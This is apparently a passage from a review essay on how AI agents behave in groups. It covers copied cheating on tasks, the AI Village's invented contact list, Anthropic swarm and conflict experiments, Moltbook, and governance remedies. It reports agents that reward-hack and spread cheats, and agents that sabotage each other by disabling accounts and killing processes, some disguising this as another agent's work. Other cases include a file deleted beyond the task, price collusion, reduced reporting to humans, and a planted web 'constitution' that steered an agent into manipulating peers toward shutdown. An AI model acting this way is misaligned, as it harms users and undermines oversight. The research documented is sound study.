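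*x*′ = *Rx*, where *R* = *k*θ/*u*

Cheating grows from a small start if *R* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Suppose each agent sees five submissions and has a 10% chance of copying a cheat. On easy problems, with *u* = 0.8, *R* is about 0.6 and honest work dilutes the cheats. On hard problems, with *u* = 0.3, *R* is about 1.7, so cheating spreads even though the agents are no more willing to cheat.

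In chains of agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, *R* was above 1 when the code they received contained comments justifying the trick. These justifications became more common and more persuasive as agents passed the code along, even after the model that started the chain was gone.

Vaid studied how cheating spread through larger networks. Each had 256 agents, who saw unlabelled code from six neighbours, and one planted agent that cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But in the networks that had a different problem, no agent cheated in any of the 3,055 submissions. The model and the kind of network were the same, so any explanation has to include the task.

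### Why a single-agent score does not predict a group

Models differ greatly in how often they cheat, even when agents work alone. The security startup Gray Swan began publishing cheating scores in December 2026. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using. Norms among agents can't explain the gap between these two models.

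A group can include many cheaters even when the model's average cheating rate is low. An average of 0.8% could come from one scenario in which the model cheats in 20% of runs and 24 others in which it never cheats. A hundred copies in the first scenario would include about 20 cheaters. The true rates may also be higher than measured. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats its cheating figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

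Even if the rate were 0.8% in every scenario, the chance that at least one of 100 independent agents cheats would be 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. A single-agent score doesn't measure how the other agents would respond to seeing one cheat. If 90% of them copied it, about half of all agents would cheat on average, with nearly all agents cheating in some groups and none in others. If none of them copied it, the rate would stay at 0.8%. None of these experiments put GPT-6.2 Astra among cheating peers, so its response is unknown.

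A high score also doesn't predict how a model will respond to an honest teammate. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 78% of cases with a silent teammate but in only 45% with an honest one. An honest teammate made almost no difference to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Gemini 3.8 Flash could respond like either model.

Working in a group can change which model looks safer. When the shared file contained no cheats, GPT-4.1 cheated in 9% of cases and GPT-5.6 Terra in 17%, a difference that could be due to chance. When it contained one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1 cheated in 86% and Terra in 58%. A tester could detect this interaction effect without running a whole group, by giving a single agent a file that contains one accepted cheat.

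## Agent teams given shared work

In the cheating experiments, an agent could gain something by breaking a rule. Most groups of agents are given more ordinary work, such as organising an event, looking for security holes or writing software together. These groups still fail, often in ways familiar to anyone who has managed people. Organisation theory, which studies how people divide work and combine the parts, makes predictions about several of these failures, and researchers have started to test them on agents.

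### What the AI Village can show

The AI Village began in April 2025 with four agents that worked two hours each weekday. By the end of that year, 11 agents were working four hours a day, and 19 models had taken part. Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) counts 15 agents, while Asterisk reports 27, working eight hours a day. Each agent has its own computer and memory file. People could join the agents' group chat until mid-2025, when the organisers stopped allowing it.

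In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky calls the events in the Village existence proofs, which show that something can happen but not how often or why. This is partly because the Village has only one copy of each model, with one memory. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded its own misclicks as software faults and then expected more faults. Nobody knows whether a fresh copy would have done the same.

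Comparisons over time have similar problems. The agents raised about $2,000 for charity in 2025 but only $510 in 2026, even though the 2026 models were much more capable. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, thinks people were less excited to follow along, partly because they could no longer join the chat and partly because AI agents were no longer a novelty. The models, the chat and the outside world all changed between the two years, so the totals alone can't show the effect of better models.

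The organisers also gave a few Village goals to a single agent, which typically did about as well as the whole Village. The group may have added very little on goals like these.

### The list of 93 people

The phantom contact list arose while the agents were planning a party for a story they had written. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one with "93" in its name, which seemed to confirm that the list existed. For four days, all four agents spent their entire working time of two hours a day trying to recover the contents.

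The agents kept searching for the list even after several people told them it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the help desk. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a log written by a language model that may contain errors, o3 reported digital fingerprints of files that weren't there. The log also reproduces an organiser's message telling the agents that the lost sign-ups they remembered had never existed. He explained that one of them had probably made the data up, "and then you all recorded it to your memory".

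These corrections partly test the sociological account, which blames the error on the lack of anyone responsible for checking claims. People did check this claim, but it survived, probably because the memory files outlast a visitor's chat message. A checker would have needed the power to edit those files. Asterisk describes agents that spent a day searching for another non-existent document, as their logs confirmed, and interpreted the human correction as gaslighting.

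The organisers eventually removed o3 because it kept spreading invented information. Tekofsky reports that GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, has not done this. Changing the model therefore seems to have removed one source of false claims, but this doesn't show how the other agents would treat false claims from a new source.

In an experiment by Anthropic, a Claude agent made a series of decisions based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent, but it could have caught the liar by comparing the scouts' overlapping reports. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models are harder to mislead, at least when other sources contradict a false claim, but in the Village the other sources were repeating it.

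Changing the memory tools has helped less. The agents can now search the Village's whole history, but according to Asterisk they seldom use it. An agent can also distort a memory on its own by summarising it. Gemini 3.1 once made a note to avoid some discussion threads because agents were only talking to themselves there. When it condensed its memory file, this sensible note became a warning about "context collapse within the simulation".

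### Forty-five agents with a forum

Anthropic compared agents that share a forum with agents that work in parallel. It gave 45 agents a forum and used the same prompt to tell each of them to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. The parallel agents had no contact with each other, and Anthropic assigned each one a part of the code to search.

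| Claude Mythos Preview | Sharing a forum | Working in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per vulnerability | about 102,000 | about 310,000 |

Anthropic considers the two methods comparable for searching each project's core code. The forum looks three times as efficient overall, but about half of the vulnerabilities its agents found were outside the core code, and the parallel agents had to stay within it. The forum agents did build tools and specialise in particular kinds of flaw, and both searches found only 12 of the same vulnerabilities.

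The methods therefore complement each other. But the experiment doesn't show that talking helped, because the agents with the forum were also free to choose where to look. A fairer comparison would give independent agents the same freedom and number of tokens. The model mattered too, since a forum group running Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 vulnerabilities.

### Twelve hours to build a game

If one agent misses a vulnerability, the others can carry on. Software is harder to write together because each part has to work with the rest. Anthropic gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents a forum, a shared code repository and 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Agents submitted changes to the game, and a change counted only once someone merged it into the main version.

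| Model | Share of changes merged | Agents working on each other's files |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Low, and fell steeply as the swarm grew | Yes, but their changes often conflicted |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | High | Hardly at all |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | High | Relatively often |

In swarms of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents submitted 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents submitted 980, but most were never merged. The newer models merged most of their changes.

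Anthropic also varied the instructions. It told some swarms only to form teams, gave others a list of teams such as programming and play testing, and in others made one agent the chief executive, whose assignments the rest had to follow. The different instructions made little difference. All the games were bad, with incomprehensible interfaces and a pace no human player could follow.

Organisation theorists define coordination as managing the dependencies between activities. A team can avoid the need for much of it by dividing the work into parts that barely depend on each other. The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents did roughly this by each keeping to their own files. Someone who looked only at the share of merged changes would mistake this separation for teamwork. Changing the model removed the conflicts, but only Sonnet 5's agents avoided them while still working on the same code.

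In an early version of the experiment, all the agents started at the same moment, and 18 of 30 gave their working copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". A list of roles can't easily prevent this kind of collision if every agent reads it the same way.

### When assignments conflict

Anthropic also gave conflicting assignments to three copies of a model. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, sometimes disguising the scripts as another agent's work.

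The agents came into conflict whichever model they ran on, so the assignments explain why the conflict began. The choice of model largely explains how it ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, though some agents locked the others out first. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or did not end. A manager who knew of all three assignments could have prevented the fight by withdrawing two of them.

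When agents' interests coincide, they can collude. In a pricing game, three to eight competing sellers with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Anthropic then changed the structure by removing every direct channel, but the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny because the public listings gave them enough information to keep colluding.

### Trouble that passed between agents

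Shapira and colleagues ran six named agents on two Discord servers. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. People started most of what the agents did, but in several cases the resulting problems spread to other agents.

One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for its server and to keep a link to it in its memory file. The constitution was on a web page that the researcher could edit, and the researcher later added "holidays" with special instructions. On one of them, Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down. Ash refused about half the time, but always gave in once the researcher reworded the instruction. It sent manipulative emails to an agent called Flux. Ash also shared the link with another agent without being instructed to, so the researcher could influence that agent too.

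Another researcher impersonated Ash's owner and said that a named man was threatening people. Ash sent the accusation to its entire mailing list.

In a third case, a researcher asked Ash and Flux to respond to each other's messages. They exchanged messages for about an hour and designed a coordination protocol nobody had requested. In an earlier exchange, Flux had mistaken its own posts for those of a second copy of itself and published its source code to compare itself with the supposed copy. This confusion had a technical cause, since the software had labelled those posts with Flux's own user ID, but it could arise only in a shared channel.

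Agreement between agents can also make a weak check look strong. Doug and Mira, the two Claude agents, received an email from someone who claimed to be their owner and said an impostor had taken over his Discord account. Both correctly rejected the email, and both checked by asking the Discord account whether it was genuine. One then praised the other for reaching the same verdict, calling it "good redundancy". But both had relied on the account's answer, and an impostor would have given the same one.

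Caution also spread between the same two agents. Doug had refused a researcher's request to move a file, while Mira had complied. After they discussed it, Mira said it would refuse such requests in future. Both ran Opus 4.6, so the model can't explain why they first responded differently. Shapira and colleagues could not find the new policy in Mira's memory files, so it may not have lasted.

The team thinks better engineering could solve some of these problems. For example, storing the owner's permanent user ID in an agent's instructions would make impersonation on Discord harder. They are less hopeful about planted instructions like those in the constitution, because a language model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text. Better separation between agents could limit how far such instructions spread, but the first agent would still be vulnerable.

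### What coordination costs

Organisation theory predicts that a team's output grows more slowly than its size, because members spend some of their time keeping each other informed. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) studied teamwork in an artificial company in which one agent acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists. On a set of long tasks, companies progressed more slowly than a single agent at first, while they were hiring and planning. Those with two or four specialists overtook it after an estimated 0.4 hours and stayed ahead. With training, the companies also developed hierarchies that limited communication overhead. In software-building tasks, the share of hires that were team leads rose from about 1% to 11%, and teams came to share information through these leads, as organisation theory would suggest.

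All the agents ran on the same model, which Zarov and colleagues had trained by rewarding the whole company for its result. On a test of advanced mathematical proofs, the model scored 23.8% as a single agent and 39.0% as a company with eight specialists. Companies did not help with coding. A single agent given the same number of tokens as a company achieved about four-fifths of the average gain, so much of that gain came from using more tokens. The company's main advantage was speed: it reached similar scores in about a third of the estimated time.

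The most useful comparison for explaining teamwork is between Zarov's model and Nemotron 3 Super, which share a base model but had different later training. Working as a company raised the scores of Zarov's model on 12 of 16 benchmarks and lowered Nemotron's on 12 of 16, so the effect of team structure depended on training.

That training may have made the agents less likely to report problems to humans. Reporting fell in two of three test scenarios, though the agents still refused harmful acts almost without exception. Zarov and colleagues suspect reporting fell because nothing in the training rewarded it, but they did not test this.

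Some models don't communicate even when they can. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model predict the output of hidden mathematical functions from a few observations. All five had the same functions, so they could save effort by sharing data, but the instructions didn't suggest it. Of 13 models, only three clearly did better with a message board. Google's Argon 4 improved from 0.629 to 0.943 out of 1, while Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5 never posted anything.

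Research on human social learning predicts that people rely on each other more when their problems overlap and when learning alone is hard. Eichhorn and colleagues varied both conditions, and the models that learned from one another followed the prediction. These models posted more when they had more functions in common, and least when each could make the most observations of its own. The theory fit the models that communicated, but it could not have predicted which models would do so.

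A lack of coordination also wastes resources. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that checked for an opening 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

### Roles and bosses

Classical organisation theory predicts that a manager with authority improves a team's work by making the team commit to clear positions. Research on language models suggests the opposite, because models tend to give way to criticism from an authority and write more vaguely. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) tested the two predictions in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*. Hierarchical and flat teams wrote market reports on the same 43 laptops, using the same roles, tools and models. The manager could return work at most twice per report in hierarchical teams,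 but could only comment in flat ones.

AI judges rated the flat teams' reports slightly more useful than the hierarchical teams' reports (4.72 out of 5, compared with 4.62) and also clearer. The hierarchical reports contained 53% more hedging words and used 51.5% more tokens. Before any revision, the hierarchical teams' drafts were indistinguishable from the flat teams' reports, so the revisions probably made them worse. In this case, changing the team structure was enough to remove a small failure. The result might not apply to work that a manager can check against a correct answer.

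Weaker models may still need a designed structure. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) reports a 25,000-task experiment in which agents that chose their own roles, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board, outperformed agents in designed hierarchies by 14%. Below a certain level of ability, fixed structures worked better. Among strong models, the way agents coordinated accounted for 44% of the variation in quality, and the choice of model for about 14%. This favours the sociological explanation, but the comparison leaves out weak models, which reduces how much the choice of model can explain.

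### Agreement and unshared facts

Groupthink is the psychologist Irving Janis's term for what happens when members of a close group value agreement so much that they stop voicing doubts. His theory predicts that such a group will settle on an answer too early and that a dissenter will help.

Agents in the Village have often agreed early on. When asked how they might use a tool for hiring humans, they expanded a scavenger hunt within five minutes into a worldwide project with buried time capsules and activities across 24 time zones, and called each other's ideas "brilliant". In a game with secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in the public chat that it was a saboteur, then denied writing it. Another agent produced the timestamped record. But according to Asterisk, the group had lost confidence in its records by the end of the day, and the agent that first noticed the confession apologised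 for spreading unverified information.

Teams can lose expertise in the same way. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?*, the Stanford researcher James Zou describes teams in which one agent knew more than the others. The expert agent was too polite to insist, and the teams tended to average their members' views. Even strong prompting hardly helped. Zou expects changing which agents talk to each other to help more.

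Psychologists study a related failure with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favour a wrong answer and each member also holds a fact the others lack. *Consilience* (2026) cites a review of such studies in people. The review found that groups talked much more about the facts everyone knew than about those only one member held, and were much less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members each had all the facts.

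*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces 65 such tasks for AI agents. In one, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. All of them know that a bridge leads to West City, a tunnel to East Town, and a driveway and walking trails to North Hill, where a mudslide has blocked the trails. Only one agent knows that the river is almost up to the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam is about to release more water. The remaining two each know part of why the tunnel is blocked. The driveway to North Hill is the only safe route, but no agent can work this out alone.

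Across 15 models, groups answered 30.1% of the tasks correctly, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. Li and colleagues also tested people on three of the tasks.

| Share of correct answers | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

The GPT-4.1 agents failed in a way familiar from human groups, but more severely. Discussion closed just over half of the gap for people and less than a third of it for the agents.

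Telling one of the four agents to dissent, as a remedy for groupthink, had opposite effects on different models. In Li and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23% to 49%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 89% to 31%. The Gemini agents had already been sharing their facts well without a dissenter, and adding one mostly hindered them.

Changes that brought out the unshared facts worked more reliably. On a set of 18 tasks, GPT-4.1 groups were right 3.7% of the time. Adding an agent that summarised the discussion after each round, a kind of shared memory, raised this to only 24.1%, because the agent couldn't summarise what no one had mentioned. When every agent had to disclose everything at the start, the groups were right 92.6% of the time. They were right 80% of the time under a lighter rule that required each agent to share one or two relevant facts, give a reason why the leading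 option might be wrong, and then weigh the evidence before voting. The models were the same throughout, so they could evidently use the facts once they had them.

Using a newer model can also prevent most of the failures without any such rule. In similar tasks with two options, Anthropic found that groups of four Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

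Adding agents seems to make the problem worse. With GPT-4.1, discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. But Li and colleagues had to write new tasks for the larger groups and tested only five tasks at that size, so some of the difference may come from the tasks.

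## Moltbook, a social network for AI agents

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, the site that Roose discussed on Hard Fork, on 28 January 2026. It works like Reddit. Members post in topical communities called submolts, comment on one another's posts and vote on them. The rules allow only AI agents to take part, but people can watch. In the naming games and the cheating experiments, researchers chose the agents and decided what they saw, whereas Moltbook's agents belonged to thousands of strangers, who could give them any personality or instruction. The site is therefore a far larger sample of agent behaviour, but it is also much harder to interpret.

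### How agents joined and posted

Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that keeps an agent working on its owner's computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an agent joined. It installed a text file of instructions, which told it to add Moltbook to its "heartbeat", a checklist that OpenClaw runs at regular intervals. The owner confirmed the account by email and with a post on X. At each visit, the agent fetched a second file from Moltbook's server and followed its instructions to read the feed and perhaps comment or post. Agents visited every few hours at first and every 30 minutes from 5 February. Moltbook could therefore change what all these agents did by editing one file.

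### What people saw, and what became of it

Within days, the site claimed to have more than 1.5 million agents. Some seemed to have founded a mock religion called Crustafarianism. Others posted manifestos against humanity or proposed a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI would start to advance beyond human control. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was also impressed at first, but soon called the site "a dumpster fire".

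The 1.5 million figure was the number of registered agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) found posts or comments from only about 56,000 agents in the first two weeks. About 17,000 people owned all 1.5 million, according to security researchers who discovered that Moltbook had left its database open. Anyone could also have used the open database to post as any agent. The site went offline on 31 January and returned on 3 February, after resetting every agent's login key.

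Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, and the site is still running. In June it listed about 2.9 million registered agents and had verified the owners of about 207,000 of them. Few of the early agents stayed active for long. By 9 March, 92.7% of those that had posted or commented at least five times had been silent for more than two days.

### How much people steered

Ning Li used the timing of posts to try to separate agents that acted on their own from those that people prompted. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person may prompt it at any moment. Li measured how uneven the gaps between posts were with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2. Gaps of 30 minutes, 30 minutes, 1 hour and 14 hours have the same average but give about 1.4.

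Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Ning Li classifies as autonomous. Another 54.8% scored above 1, which Li treats as a sign of human influence, and the rest scored in between.

However, an agent can post irregularly even if nobody prompts it. Suppose it wakes exactly every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time. Its coefficient of variation is then √(1 − *p*), which is below 0.5 only if *p* is above 0.75. An agent that posts half the times it wakes scores 0.71, so it doesn't count as autonomous. The outage could distort the scores more. An agent with 20 posts exactly four hours apart, except for one gap of almost three days, would score close to 2.

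Zerhoudi and colleagues applied the same measure to the 100 most active agents still posting in March and found 99 of them irregular. They took this as a sign of scripted automation, because the agents acted in rapid bursts, often with less than a second between actions. In the other study, the same kind of evidence was interpreted as a sign of possible human involvement.

Ning Li also used the outage to test the timing measure, since owners had to log their agents back in by hand. But Li reports in one place that the human-influenced agents returned first and in another that the autonomous ones did, so the test provides little evidence for or against the measure.

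The paper looks for the first agent to post on each of six themes that made headlines, including consciousness, the religion and hostility to humans. None of these agents was clearly autonomous, but the timing measure could classify only four of the six, and four agents picked at random would include no autonomous one about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). Anti-human posts fell from 0.43% of the total before the outage to 0.06% afterwards. Ning Li attributes this to the loss of human prompting, but a fad dying out would produce a similar drop.

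The evidence that people intervened in particular cases is more convincing. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Ning Li's initial sample, nearly all on one day. When more than one of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests a single operator. Agents constantly used the phrase "my human", which appeared in Moltbook's instructions along with the suggestion to share something they had helped their human with. People clearly influenced some of what made Moltbook famous, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much of the site's content they wrote or prompted.

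### Whether agents answered one another

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days. About 60% of the posts received no comments. Among threads with comments, 85.6% had no replies to those comments, and 91.4% of authors never wrote in their own thread. Only 3.3% of links between agents ran in both directions, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. In Ning Li's smaller sample, the figure was 1.1%.

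The agents could hold a conversation. *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026) compares Moltbook with similar Reddit communities and reports that agents returned to the discussion only 1.2% of the time when someone challenged what they had written. When they did return, they often made a real correction.

One likely reason for their absence is that, until about 1 March, the checklist had no step for agents to look for replies to their posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found six changes in archived copies of Moltbook's instructions and compared what agents did before and after each. The table shows some of the results.

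| Change in the instructions | What happened next |
|---|---|
| 8 February: limits on what new agents can do on their first day | Average first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
| 14 February: no cryptocurrency promotion in the largest community | Cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83% |
| About 1 March: agents should not post "just because it's been a while" | Posts per day fell by 48% |
| About 1 March: replying to activity on one's own posts becomes the top priority | Authors took part in about 13% of threads, as before |

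They conclude that hard limits work and that agents ignore soft guidance until it becomes an explicit step. The last two rows fit this poorly, because advice came before the large fall in posting and an explicit step had no visible effect. However, the data cover only four days after that step was added, and there was no control group. Still, the sudden fall in new agents' activity is hard to explain without the new limits. This strongly supports a technical explanation of how busy Moltbook was, and it means that the lack of conversation is weak evidence of what the same agents would do with other instructions.

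### Social-looking text and social influence

A language model that has learned from millions of forum threads can write jokes, quarrels and creeds that could read exactly the same if no other agent existed. If Farrell and Shalizi are right that models replay human culture, we would expect models to write this kind of text on a forum.

Social influence has occurred only if an agent's behavior changes, the change can be traced to other agents, and the change does not appear in a control that breaks the connection with them. A shuffled control keeps the data but scrambles which agent received what. An isolated control runs the same agent with the same instructions but without the other agents' posts.

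In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) made two comparisons of this kind, using 290,251 posts from before 9 February. They first tested whether agents learned from votes. They took a run of, say, ten posts by one agent and picked the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest. If the agent learned from votes, its next ten posts should be more like the highest-scoring three and less like the lowest-scoring three. They then shuffled the scores among the ten posts and repeated the calculation. The real scores predicted the agent's later posts no better than the shuffled ones.

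The second comparison concerned agents that commented on another agent's post. Software turned each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar numbers. Li, Li and Zhou measured how closely an agent's own posts from before and after the comment resembled the post it commented on. As a control, they did the same with random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on.

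The control matters because an agent can become more similar to a post without being influenced by it. Suppose an agent's similarity to the post rises from 0.20 to 0.26 after it comments. If its similarity to the random posts also rises by 0.06, perhaps because every agent is discussing the outage, the comment explains none of the change. In the data, the two distributions largely overlapped, and both centred on zero.

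No lasting leaders appeared either, as the agents that attracted the most attention changed from day to day. Li, Li and Zhou also published 45 posts asking for the most influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received recommendations of real users or posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted just 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments, so agents hardly used votes to enforce norms.

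These results are stronger evidence against a large, general effect than against a small or local one. The data cover less than two weeks, and averages can hide large changes in a few agents. The second comparison uses windows of 20 posts, so it includes only agents that posted at least 40 times, and the most active agents' writing drifted least. Votes may have been too weak a signal to learn from, because more than half of all posts received no upvotes. The studies also disagree about whether agents had any memory between visits, and lasting influence would be surprising if they had none.

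### Communities that grew apart

Over a longer period, Moltbook's communities did come to look like separate cultures. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, followed 42 of them over 100 days. The average difference between two communities' vocabularies rose from 0.39 to 0.52, on a standard measure that is 0 when both use the same words equally often. Within many specialised communities, posts also became more alike.

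Newcomers already wrote like the community they joined, and agents that fitted in remained active longer. Agents that stayed for a long time did not become more alike, which suggests that they had not picked up local ways of writing.

For example, suppose a community has five agents that write about poetry and five that write about trading. If the poets leave and five more traders arrive, the community will have a uniform vocabulary even though no agent has changed its own. Such sorting is also a sociological explanation, since it concerns who belongs to which group, but it doesn't involve influence. Li, Han and colleagues cite a proof by Shalizi and a co-author that, in general, observational data alone cannot distinguish sorting from influence.

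Their evidence does not rule out the possibility that the posts in a newcomer's prompt influenced it. They measured how well a newcomer fitted in from its first post, but the agent may have read the community's feed before writing that post. *Got a Secret?* (2026) argues more generally that agents can be influenced by a community's norms without internalising them, simply by seeing other agents' posts. Researchers could test for this influence by giving some newcomers the real feed and others only the community's name and description.

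The tone of replies may show the same short-lived effect. In *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026) used software to label almost 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments as negative, neutral or positive. Negative posts drew 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones. About 30% of replies to negative texts were negative, compared with about 20% of all comments, though more than half were neutral. The difference could come from the tone of the negative texts or from their unpleasant subjects. The researchers found little sign that negativity carried over to the next day.

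The agents' habit of staying on topic could also be mistaken for a local norm. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports that 93% of posts in the security community were about security, and suggests that agents may have inherited the habit from Reddit text in their training data. The habit was not universal, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found no travel content in the travel community.

### Two readings of the same site

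The best statistical case for calling Moltbook a society comes from *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), which analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. As in human communities, a few members and posts accounted for much of the activity, and attention to a post faded in a similar way. But upvotes grew more slowly than the length of a discussion, whereas among people the two keep pace.

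Those similarities are real, but they can arise without agents learning from one another. A feed that favours recent or popular posts can concentrate attention on a few of them while attention to the rest fades, whoever is reading. Activity can also be uneven if owners run their agents at very different speeds.

On Moltbook, tens of thousands of agents were reading and answering text from other agents outside any laboratory, as the people who saw it as a first large agent society pointed out. Sceptics were right that the famous posts were poor evidence of what agents do unprompted. But some of them were too dismissive, because a post that imitates science fiction can still affect the next agent that reads it. The controlled experiments on conventions and cheating, in which researchers could vary the agents' inputs, found such effects.

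Meta could look for norms on Moltbook by randomly choosing which agents see a harmless new custom, such as ending a post with a one-line summary. If the agents that saw it adopted it more often than the others, that would be social influence. If they kept it up after the examples disappeared from their feeds, and passed it on to newcomers, it would be the first well-documented norm on Moltbook.

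## Rules and institutions as remedies

Moltbook's operators cut new agents' activity by changing the site's rules, without retraining any model. Several writers want to govern agents this way on a larger scale, with norms, reputations, ways for agents to report one another and enforced penalties. The technical alternative is to change the models, their tasks or what they can access.

### The world that agents share

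Bariach and Law make the case for institutions with a parable. A hundred fishing boats are heading out when they receive a radio message to turn back because of whales. Ninety obey, but the other ten carry on and bring home a catch without consequences. Bariach and Law ask how many boats will turn back next time. They argue that AI agents will soon face a similar choice, with no authority, fines or reputations to keep them in line. They call this a "digital state of nature", after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a common power over them would live in constant strife.

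Bariach and Law still consider training essential, but they think it can't be enough, because well-behaved agents may behave badly together and any open environment will also contain agents that are badly aligned or not aligned at all. Morris, who regards groups of AI agents as tribes, also sees them as a governance problem.

The parable doesn't explain how disobedience would spread among AI agents. An agent's weights don't change because another agent did better, whereas a captain who comes home with nothing may be tempted to copy the others. With agents, the pressure is more likely to come from owners. Suppose that after each trip, a fifth of the owners whose boats turned back switch to the kind of agent that carries on. The share of boats that obey falls from 90% to 72%, then 58%, then 46%, although no agent has learned anything. A fine would stop this if it made disobedience unprofitable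 for owners. If a catch is worth $1,000 and one offender in four is caught, the fine has to be more than $4,000.

Some problems would remain even if every agent behaved properly. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a week in which Claude agents bought and sold items for 69 Anthropic employees. In some runs, each person received either a stronger or a weaker model at random. The same broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one. People with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage and rated their deals about as fair as people with the stronger model did.

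Baronchelli rejects Hobbes's solution of a single sovereign. He thinks the more likely outcome is that a few platforms will govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He prefers several institutions with different powers, and wants people harmed by the agents' dealings to be able to reach someone with the authority to remedy the harm.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

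Which institution would help depends on what has gone wrong. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes three types of failure.

| Failure | What happens | Some remedies they suggest exploring |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to cooperate | Communication, norms and conventions |
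| Conflict | Agents with different goals fail to cooperate | Incentives from peers, trust, governance |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where people don't want them to | Detecting and reducing collusion |

More cooperation solves miscoordination but can make collusion worse. Two agents that each pick one of two jobs at random will duplicate each other's work half the time, and a single message can prevent this. But two competing sellers can use the same kind of message to fix a price. Removing the message channel may not stop collusion, since the sellers in Anthropic's pricing game kept matching prices through the public listings.

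Training is less able to remove conflict than any other failure. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents can each be aligned with their own users and still conflict if those users' interests diverge. An agent negotiating for a landlord and one negotiating for a tenant should disagree about the rent. People deal with such disagreements through contracts and courts, which don't require both sides to want the same thing.

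Training involves the same trade-offs. William Anderson, who works at the foundation that published the report, predicts in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that purely cooperative training will make agents defer to a group. OpenAI believes such deference contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, which Anderson counts as collusion because the agents were supposed to work independently. If developers instead reward each agent for its own contribution, agents may claim too much credit or hide their work from one another.

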